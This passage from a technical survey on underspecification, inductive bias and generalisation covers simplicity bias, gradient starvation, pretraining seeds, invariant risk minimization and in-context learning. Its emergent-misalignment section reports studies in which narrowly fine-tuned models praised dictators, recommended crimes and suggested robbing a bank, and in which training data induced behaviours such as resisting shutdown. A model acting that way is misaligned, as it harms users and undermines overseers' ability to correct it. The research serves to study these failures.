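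When colour and shape conflict, colour usually determines the sign of the output because its input is the larger number. A small change in colour's weight therefore reduces the error more than the same change in shape's, so colour's weight grows faster. If an engineer had recorded shape as $4s$ instead of $s$, the data would contain the same information, but training from zero would end at weights of (0.1, 0.2). A red square, now (2, −4), would get an output of −0.6, so shape would determine the sign.

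Colour also reduces how much the predictor learns about shape. If the predictor received only shape, training would raise $w_2$ to 1. When it receives both cues, both reduce the same error, which reaches zero when $w_2$ is only 0.2. If colour's number is $c$ times as large as shape's, training from zero weights ends with $w_2$ at $1/(1+c^2)$, which shrinks as $c$ grows.

### Simplicity bias

Deep networks build their own cues from pixels or words, so it is less obvious which cue will be the strong one. A common answer is that it will be the simplest cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using datasets in which they could measure a cue's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes. Every coordinate of the input predicted the label perfectly. One coordinate needed a single cut, while each of the others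 needed four because the classes alternated in five bands along it.

The researchers then shuffled coordinates between test examples to see which ones the trained networks relied on. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced a ranking score from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance), while shuffling all the banded coordinates at once left it at 1.0. The result held even with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple coordinate.

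Shape keeps a fifth of the influence in the two-cue model, but Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored the complex cues completely. They found this both on artificial coordinates and on images that stacked a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on a photograph (a car or a truck), with each digit always paired with the same vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

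In another of their experiments, the simple cue was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex cues still allowed 100%. The networks followed the simple cue anyway and scored about 95% on held-out data, even after a search over four training settings. Such a predictor is outside $F^*$ for any tolerance below five points. Here the inductive bias outweighed a difference in accuracy, rather than only choosing among equally accurate predictors. Combining several independently trained networks helped little, because all of them used the same cue.

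These datasets were designed to make simplicity measurable, but it is harder to say which of two cues in an ordinary photograph is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A preference for simplicity is also not always harmful. It is a standard explanation of why large networks, which could memorise their training data, usually do well on held-out examples.

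### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low confidence in the right label, and with this loss a strong cue can hold back a weak one in much the same way as colour held back shape. If $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $f$ the network's output, the loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, and the example's pull on the parameters is proportional to

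$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{yf}}$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $f$ is near zero. Once the network has used colour to reach $yf = 5$, the factor is below 0.007. The example then contributes very little to the learning of any cue it contains, including cues the network has barely begun to use. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where frequent features starved rarer ones.

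In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their parameters. They proved that when the training dynamics couple two features of unequal strength, strengthening the dominant one reduces the network's final response to the other. To counter this, they proposed penalizing large outputs. The penalty keeps the dominant feature from driving outputs to extremes, which leaves some gradient for the other features.

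The penalty directly changes which member of $F^*$ training returns. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the usual way scored 92.8% on held-out images, and one trained with the penalty scored 92.9%. On the same images, each altered slightly in the way most likely to cause an error, the ordinary network scored 30.1% and the one trained with the penalty scored 67.7%.

Two of their better-known results are less clear evidence about underspecification. In Colored MNIST, the ink colour of a digit matches its label in 80 to 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape can't exceed 75% accuracy in training and colour is the better predictor there, which makes this a structural conflict. The researchers also tuned their settings on the test distribution,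 and present the result only as a probe of what the penalty can do. In a task that involved telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, the penalty raised accuracy for blond men, the group with the worst results, from 40% to 83%. It also lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%, so the two networks count as equally good only if $\varepsilon$ is three points or more.

### The effect of pretraining

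Recording shape on a larger scale was enough to make the two-cue model rely mainly on shape. Pretraining can have a similar effect on a network, because it determines how the network represents its inputs and therefore which cues are easy to use when it is later trained on a smaller dataset. The BERT experiments showed that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning, but they did not isolate the cause.

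Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the effect of pretraining in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 copies of a six-layer language model that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates. To predict the statements well, a model had to build some kind of internal map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every copy to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The cases that could distinguish the fine-tuned models from one another mixed cities from the two groups.

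All 278 copies finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median copy answered 89% of new single-group questions correctly to within 10 degrees. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across copies. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which copies would do well. Of the 27 copies with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 best on mixed questions, about as many as a random selection would contain. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for copies near the boundary between good and bad.

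To check that the internal map was responsible, Yang and Park trained two poor copies to reproduce a good copy's internal activity on ordinary pretraining text. After fine-tuning, these copies answered 28% and 27% of mixed questions correctly. Training them to reproduce the good copy's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, even though it made their predictions on the text very similar to the good copy's. So two pretrained models can make nearly the same predictions and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning data. A similar transfer worked in two versions of Pythia, a small public language model.

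*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) provides related evidence from ordinary language models. It examined which facts a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activity could recover before fine-tuning. In all 11 models tested, new relations built on the recoverable facts generalised better after fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model got an answer wrong, the error tended to match what the weighted sum would have given. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if fine-tuning relied most on information that pretraining had already made easy to recover.

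### Narrow and broad lessons

In language models, the rules that fit the training data can also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, summarises the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

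Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which the assistant writes insecure code. The examples fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to act with ill will towards the user. Both lessons lead to insecure code, so they differ only on questions about other subjects. In a control where the user asked for the same flawed code for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The request gives the code an innocent purpose, so helpfulness explains the examples at least as well as ill will does.

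In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the broad misalignment may draw on something already present in the model.

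The broad lesson a model learns can also be unrelated to morality. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later result from Betley and colleagues, in which training on outdated names for birds led a model to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues call this "weird generalization". Using old bird names and speaking as a person of that period both fit the data.

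Ye and colleagues then searched automatically for more such cases. They found 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When asked to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search selected for side effects, the number of datasets found is weak evidence of how often ordinary data have them. But many of the effects also appeared in models of other families and sizes, and another model could often predict them, which suggests that the choice between fitting lessons is far from random.

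### Why the broad lesson wins

One explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. This is roughly similar to the two-cue model, where gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They found no schedule that matched another's training loss and gave clearly better behaviour on other topics. As with reruns from different seeds, failing to find such a solution doesn't show that none exists.

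Another explanation is that the model already learned the broad lesson in pretraining. Training on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author, and a careless or malicious author is a simple explanation for a set of bad answers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, they found stories about villains and domination.

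Nadaf contrasts this account with one in which the model infers nothing about an author, and the parameter changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. To compare the two, Nadaf looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated fields. Blocking this activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it, as one would expect if varied bad advice were stronger evidence of a bad author.

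The rest of Nadaf's evidence is more mixed. Blocking the persona also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it did not produce a model that had learned only that task. The same model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also make a model forget some of its safety training, whatever the new data contain. One of their results fits this idea. They trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Wang and colleagues have evidence that forgetting is not the whole explanation. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had little to forget,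 became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Both processes may contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the data. The measurements are also somewhat fragile, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

### Identical fine-tuning after different earlier training

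The most direct way to test whether earlier training decides which lesson a model takes from fine-tuning is to vary the earlier training and keep the fine-tuning data the same. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did this with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher's motive could be to follow a charter, which ranks crews by fairness and qualifications and never mentions cost, or to choose the cheapest crew. In a step known as midtraining, the team continued the pretraining of a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other. Both versions then received the same 8,192 fine-tuning examples, in which the crew chosen by the charter was always also the cheapest.

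When the researchers tested cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained earlier on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the other chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. In the two-cue model, this is like starting from different values of $t$ and training on the same blocks.

The effect varies with the model and the fine-tuning method. In the smallest model tested, with four billion parameters, midtraining had no effect at any dose. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% when fine-tuning used written examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The smaller gain with reinforcement learning is a little surprising. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the solution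 closest to the starting model, so it might have been expected to preserve the effect of midtraining.

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier result on "model spec midtraining", a method from Li and colleagues (2026). The midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the fine-tuning examples expressed only the liking. If midtraining changes what a model learns from those examples, the two stages together should shift its wider attitudes by more than the sum of their separate effects. For an attitude score $T$, with $M$ for midtraining and $A$ for fine-tuning on the cheese examples, this means

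$$T(M, A) - T(\text{no } M, A) - T(M, \text{no } A) + T(\text{no } M, \text{no } A) > 0$$

Of the twelve comparisons across six models and two attitudes, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the documents about America raised pro-American sentiment more without the cheese examples than with them. Documents can evidently change a model's attitudes directly, without changing how it generalizes from later data.

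In the crew experiment, a small number of distinguishing cases outweighed midtraining. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the right answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required a different one. The charter-trained model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

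## When does more varied training data settle the choice?

Varied data settle the choice between two rules when they include cases on which the rules disagree. In the two-cue model, one such case is enough. The original blocks all impose the same equation on the weights, $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which leaves a line of perfect rules. Suppose the designer intends shape and adds some red squares, which have the input (2, −1) and the label −1 for bin B. A perfect rule must then also satisfy

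$$2w_1 - w_2 = -1$$

and the only weights that satisfy both equations are (0, 1), the pure shape rule. Training now ends there from any starting weights, if it runs for long enough and the red squares bring no new cue with them. One extra equation is enough because the model had only one undetermined direction. A linear model with a thousand undetermined directions would need a thousand independent equations.

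Training may take a long time to reach the shape rule. If red squares make up a fraction $a$ of the data, the average loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1-a}{2}(2w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \frac{a}{2}(2w_1 - w_2 + 1)^2$$

The speed of gradient descent in any direction depends on how sharply the loss curves there. The matrix of second derivatives has trace 5 and determinant $16a(1-a)$, so for small $a$ its eigenvalues are about 5 and $16a/5 = 3.2a$. The loss is steep in the direction that the ordinary blocks determine and almost flat in the ambiguous direction. Step sizes above about 0.4 make training unstable in the steep direction, so each step removes at most a fraction of about $1.3a$ of the remaining error in the flat direction. The number of steps needed is therefore on the order of $1/a$.

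With a step size of 0.2, a model trained from zero weights fits the ordinary blocks almost immediately, at weights close to (0.4, 0.2), but still sorts red squares by colour. It needs about 73 steps to start sorting them by shape if they make up 1% of the data, and about 7,300 if they make up 0.01%. In the second case, an engineer who stopped after 1,000 steps would have a model that follows colour and is wrong on only one held-out block in 10,000. Inductive bias therefore still determines which model the engineer gets by stopping early, even though the rare distinguishing cases determine where training would eventually end.

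Khanzadeh and colleagues found a similar result with image networks in their coloured-digit experiment. Networks trained only on digits whose hue varied with their size gave predictions that differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of edits. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random hue, this rate fell as the training set grew, reaching 3%.

Without such cases, a larger training set doesn't guarantee low error, because the worst-case error is at least half the greatest disagreement among the rules that fit the data. In the digit experiment, the hue and shape rules alone put this minimum at 13%. A network can still have a lower error if its inductive bias favours the intended rule. For example, the networks that learned hue would have been nearly perfect if the designer had wanted hue.

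### Choosing the cases

A designer who knows the competing rules can create cases that distinguish them instead of waiting for such cases to appear. If red squares make up 0.01% of blocks, the first one will appear after 10,000 blocks on average, but painting a square red takes a minute. Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with candidate models that all fit the observations, and finds the least resource-intensive intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the situation, for which two of them predict different results. The experimenter makes that change, observes what the real system does, and discards every model that predicted something else. These steps repeat until no intervention within a resource limit would distinguish any of the remaining models.

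If the true system was among the original candidates, no observation can have eliminated it, so it is one of the survivors. Since the survivors all agree, any of them correctly predicts the system's answer to every permitted intervention within the limit. Anyone can check that the survivors agree, and therefore when to stop, without knowing which candidate is true. The number of interventions can be small. If the candidates fall into $C$ groups that behave differently and each answer is yes or no, the worst case requires at least $\log_2 C$ interventions, which is ten for a thousand groups.

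The researchers tested the procedure by auditing 18 small networks on ten images each. The candidates were accounts of how a network used the shape and hue of each digit. Recolouring a digit carried a penalty equal to the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and swapping it for a digit of the other size class carried a penalty of 1. Certifying all edits with a penalty of up to 0.5 took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total penalty of 4.0. The total was 5.3 when interventions were picked at random from those that separated candidates, and 33.9 when they were picked at random from all interventions. Most of the reduction from 33.9 to 4.0 therefore came from testing only where the candidates disagreed.

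The true account was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct. But each certificate covers edits to only one image, so a new image needs a new audit.

The procedure can issue a false certificate when the truth is not among the candidates. In three of the networks, one digit influenced the output by a route that none of the candidates included. Intervening directly on the internal unit supposed to represent this digit had no effect, although every candidate predicted one. The procedure never tried this intervention because the candidates agreed about it. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of these runs ended in a false certificate. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false certificates. Anyone who selects test cases by disagreement should therefore also choose some at random.

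### Learning from several environments

Engineers often can't edit the inputs but can collect data in several places. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to use the differences between such environments. Its motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier learns to rely on the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. But the share of cows photographed on grass may vary by country, perhaps from 80% in one to 90% in another. This difference suggests that the landscape is an unreliable cue, and engineers lose this information when they pool the photographs.

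A small numerical example shows how to use it. A cause $X_1$ influences the quantity to predict, $Y$, which in turn influences an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from both inputs has weights of 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both. This is the only relationship that stays the same, and the only one that still holds if someone later interferes with $X_2$.

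This is a structural conflict rather than underspecification. In the first environment, ignoring $X_2$ raises the average squared error from about 0.9 to 10, so the invariant rule is far outside $F^*$ and ordinary training would never select it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) changes what training optimizes. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every environment:

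$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version multiplies the predictor's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and adds a penalty if any environment would benefit from changing it:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

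Arjovsky and colleagues proved that in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across enough training environments is invariant across all environments. For inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, the required number is $d - r + d/r$, which is 52 when $d$ is 100 and $r$ is 50. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways, so two random halves of a single dataset count as one. The researchers considered the required number pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they had no corresponding theorem for non-linear models.

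### How many environments are enough

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires in a simple linear model. Each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is always the same, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. With unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, the best solution to the IRM problem is the intended predictor if and only if $E > d_e$.

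For example, suppose two environmental features, colour and size, both help to sort blocks. A feature's strength is how far its average moves with the label, in units of its noise. In one workshop, colour has a strength of 2 and size a strength of 1. In another, the strengths are 1 and 2. Each feature varies between the workshops, but the average of their sum moves by 3 in both. Because the sum also contains the noise of both features, its strength is about 2.1. The same classifier based on this sum is therefore optimal in both workshops, so it passes the invariance test even though neither feature would pass alone. In a third workshop where both strengths are 1, the average of the sum would move by only 2, and the classifier would fail the test. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and with $d_e$ features to combine, up to $d_e$ such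 equations usually have a solution.

IRM can even select the misleading combination. Suppose shape is the only invariant feature, with a strength of 1. A predictor based on shape is then right 84% of the time, while one based on the sum of colour and size is right 98% of the time in both workshops. If both strengths changed sign in a new workshop, the colour-and-size predictor's accuracy would fall to 2%. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower error than the intended predictor.

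Their result for non-linear models is more discouraging. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features inside a ball around each training environment's typical inputs, and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. The fraction of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 1,000 features and moderately sized balls, it is below one in a trillion, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the balls. The only remedy within their analysis is to have training environments that approximately cover the range of possible ones, in which case ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

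The theorem proves that such a bad predictor exists and that the IRM objective alone cannot rule it out. It does not address whether gradient descent would learn a rule with such odd boundaries, which depends on its inductive bias.

A training method can miss the invariant predictor even when it has enough environments to identify it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a family of problems with two binary inputs in which two environments are always enough in principle. The practical version of IRM can still fail on these problems because its penalty accepts some predictors that are not invariant.

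The number of environments required also depends on the method and the assumptions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar model in which the spread of the environmental features and the correlations among them also vary at random between environments. Ordinary training and IRM still need more environments than there are environmental features. The paper's own method divides the environments into small groups and, using one group at a time, keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread, for a given label, is the same throughout the group. A misleading combination may match by coincidence in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round discards a constant share of the remaining features, so the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from a thousand environmental features to a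 million would roughly double the number of environments needed.

This guarantee assumes that, for each label, the intended features have the same distribution in every environment. The assumption would fail in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the spread of $X_1$ differs between the environments. Chen and colleagues also cite two evaluations in which IRM and similar methods did not consistently outperform ordinary training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats IRM in large networks as one bias among many, and warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the problem "doubly underspecified" in practice, because engineers see only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each.

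### Randomly sampled environments

The pessimistic counts come from demanding a predictor that works in every possible environment, including ones where a correlation reverses. If it only has to work in most environments of the kind that supplied the training data, a simple calculation gives a more favourable answer. Call a predictor bad if its error is unacceptable in more than a fraction $\gamma$ of environments. The probability that a given bad predictor looks acceptable in all of $n$ randomly chosen environments is at most $(1-\gamma)^n$. With $m$ candidate predictors and enough data from each environment, the probability that any bad one looks acceptable everywhere is below $\delta$ when

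$$n \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

For a thousand candidates, $\gamma = 5\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, this comes to about 230 environments. A million candidates would need about 370.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, extend this kind of reasoning to infinite sets of predictors. They replace the number of candidates with the "domain shattering dimension". This is the size of the largest group of domains (environments) such that, for every way of dividing the group in two, some predictor does well on one part and badly on the other. A predictor's success in some of these domains is therefore no evidence about how it will do in the others. The number of domains a learner needs is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

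The dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. For a large neural network, this limit is too high to be useful. But the dimension can be far lower, and is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike. Dwork and colleagues assume nothing about how the domains are related except that a single predictor does acceptably well on all of them. Their learner picks the predictor whose worst error across the observed domains is lowest. Average error would be a poor guide because an average of 25% could mean complete failure in a quarter of the domains.

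This guarantee also requires coverage, but of environments instead of inputs. If an engineer samples 230 hospitals, all in rich countries, the sample is good evidence about the next hospital in a rich country but provides no guarantee about a rural clinic elsewhere.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assumed an agent that already copes with a large set of distribution shifts and worked out what it must have learned. The agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the difference between the best attainable expected utility and its own. The shifts are interventions that change variables in the environment, such as moving an object or adding noise to a measurement, and random mixtures of these interventions.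 The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

They proved that for almost all such environments, if an agent has zero regret under every one of these shifts, one can use its policy to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. This model specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, one can reconstruct an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any of the shifts.

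The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a lamp is lit. Someone turns on a switch and then, with probability $1 - p$, forces the lamp off. If the switch alone lights the lamp with probability $q$, the lamp is lit with probability $pq$, and an optimal agent changes its guess from "lit" to "unlit" when $pq$ falls below one half. If the agent changes its guess at $p = 0.625$, then $q$ must be 0.8, so an observer who sees only the agent's guesses can learn how strongly the switch affects the lamp.

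This result mostly limits what training data can achieve. The joint distribution of two variables usually doesn't reveal which one causes the other, and a learner must know this to be robust to interventions on both. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method or architecture can guarantee robustness to all these shifts. Richens and Everitt state that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but does not ensure that it can.

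The theorems apply only to agents that are robust to a very large set of shifts, and only to tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as classification. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on their surroundings. The theorems also assume a given utility function, so they concern an agent's knowledge of the world rather than its choice of goal. An agent with a different utility function could use the same causal model equally well.

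### Task diversity

In all these cases, variety helps by ruling out unwanted rules. Experiments on in-context learning suggest that it can also help when the unwanted rule still fits the training data slightly better. In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and a task simple enough to have known solutions.

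Each training sequence consisted of up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, where $x$ and the hidden vector $w$ had eight dimensions. The transformer had to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. Every $w$ came from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, or tasks. One good strategy is to memorise the list, check which of its vectors fit the pairs seen so far, and average them according to how well they fit:

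$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Another is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates $w$ from the pairs alone and works for any $w$:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far. The memorising strategy is optimal on the training distribution, though its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the list of training tasks grows. Ridge regression is optimal on new tasks.

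With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then increased the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra data made the transformers more like the memorising strategy and worse on new tasks. With about 33,000 tasks or more, it brought them closer to ridge regression, although memorising would still have given a lower training loss. Even with about 33,000 tasks, a standard training run contained nearly 4,000 sequences from each.

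Every training sequence came from a task on the list, so adding tasks did not exclude memorisation as red squares exclude the colour rule. The additional tasks reduced what the transformer could gain by memorising, and perhaps made memorising harder, until its inductive bias led it to the general method. The effects of other settings fit this interpretation. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold.

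The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder, nearly in proportion to the dimension of the vectors. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 dimensions, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number of tasks needed to fill the space of possible vectors densely grows exponentially with the dimension, so the transformers cannot have succeeded by having a similar training task for every new one.

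*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later found the same transition from memorising to generalising in every setting it examined, including one about drawing balls from urns. The threshold may be a true boundary, above which a transformer would never memorise, or only the point at which memorising takes longer than anyone trains. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a true boundary, using sequences from random processes called chains. Above roughly 256 chains, transformers could memorise only some of them, and extrapolating the trend suggests that they would memorise none above about 5,000.

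*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the effect in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. On ten-dimensional problems, the loss on new tasks falls throughout training with 100 training tasks, but with only 10 it rises as the model memorises. The training loss falls steadily in both cases, so it cannot be used on its own to tell them apart.

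## When does added variety only move the ambiguity?

Red squares settle the choice between colour and shape only if they bring no new cue with them. Suppose that all the circles are also smooth and all the squares, red or blue, are rough. The predictor now receives a third number for texture, 2 for smooth and −2 for rough. A perfect rule must satisfy one equation for the original blocks and one for the red squares:

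$$2w_1 + w_2 + 2w_3 = 1, \qquad 2w_1 - w_2 - 2w_3 = -1$$

Adding the two equations gives $w_1 = 0$, so no perfect rule uses colour. The remaining condition is $w_2 + 2w_3 = 1$, so the ambiguity is now between texture and shape instead of colour and shape. Training from zero weights ends at (0, 0.2, 0.4). A rough circle then gets an output of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the predictor puts it in bin B with the squares.

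| Block | In training after adding red squares? | Shape rule | Texture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red smooth circle | yes | A | A |
| Blue rough square | yes | B | B |
| Red rough square | yes | B | B |
| Blue smooth circle | no | A | A |
| Rough circle, red or blue | no | A | B |
| Smooth square, red or blue | no | B | A |

### The general argument

The blocks example illustrates a more general argument. Suppose training covers only some situations, and the function class contains predictors that agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. Then $F^*$ has more than one member. More varied data can remove members by covering more situations, but at least two remain as long as both conditions still hold. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is above zero, new data can even return a rule to $F^*$, because the rule's old mistakes become a smaller share of the total.

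Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit the training data in a finite case. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the learner has seen the right answer for $m$ inputs, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit. At any unseen input, these functions divide equally among the $k$ answers. Three cues with two values each make eight kinds of block. Training on the two original kinds therefore leaves $2^6 = 64$ rules, and adding red squares reduces this to 32. Of these, 16 put a red rough circle in bin A and 16 put it in bin B. Each further kind of block halves the number, and a single rule remains only when training has covered all eight. Twenty such cues would make over a million kinds.

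The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the architecture. Twenty independent kinds of block would be enough for a linear rule with 20 weights, but large networks can express far more functions, so the data have to exclude more of them.

### Grue and no free lunch

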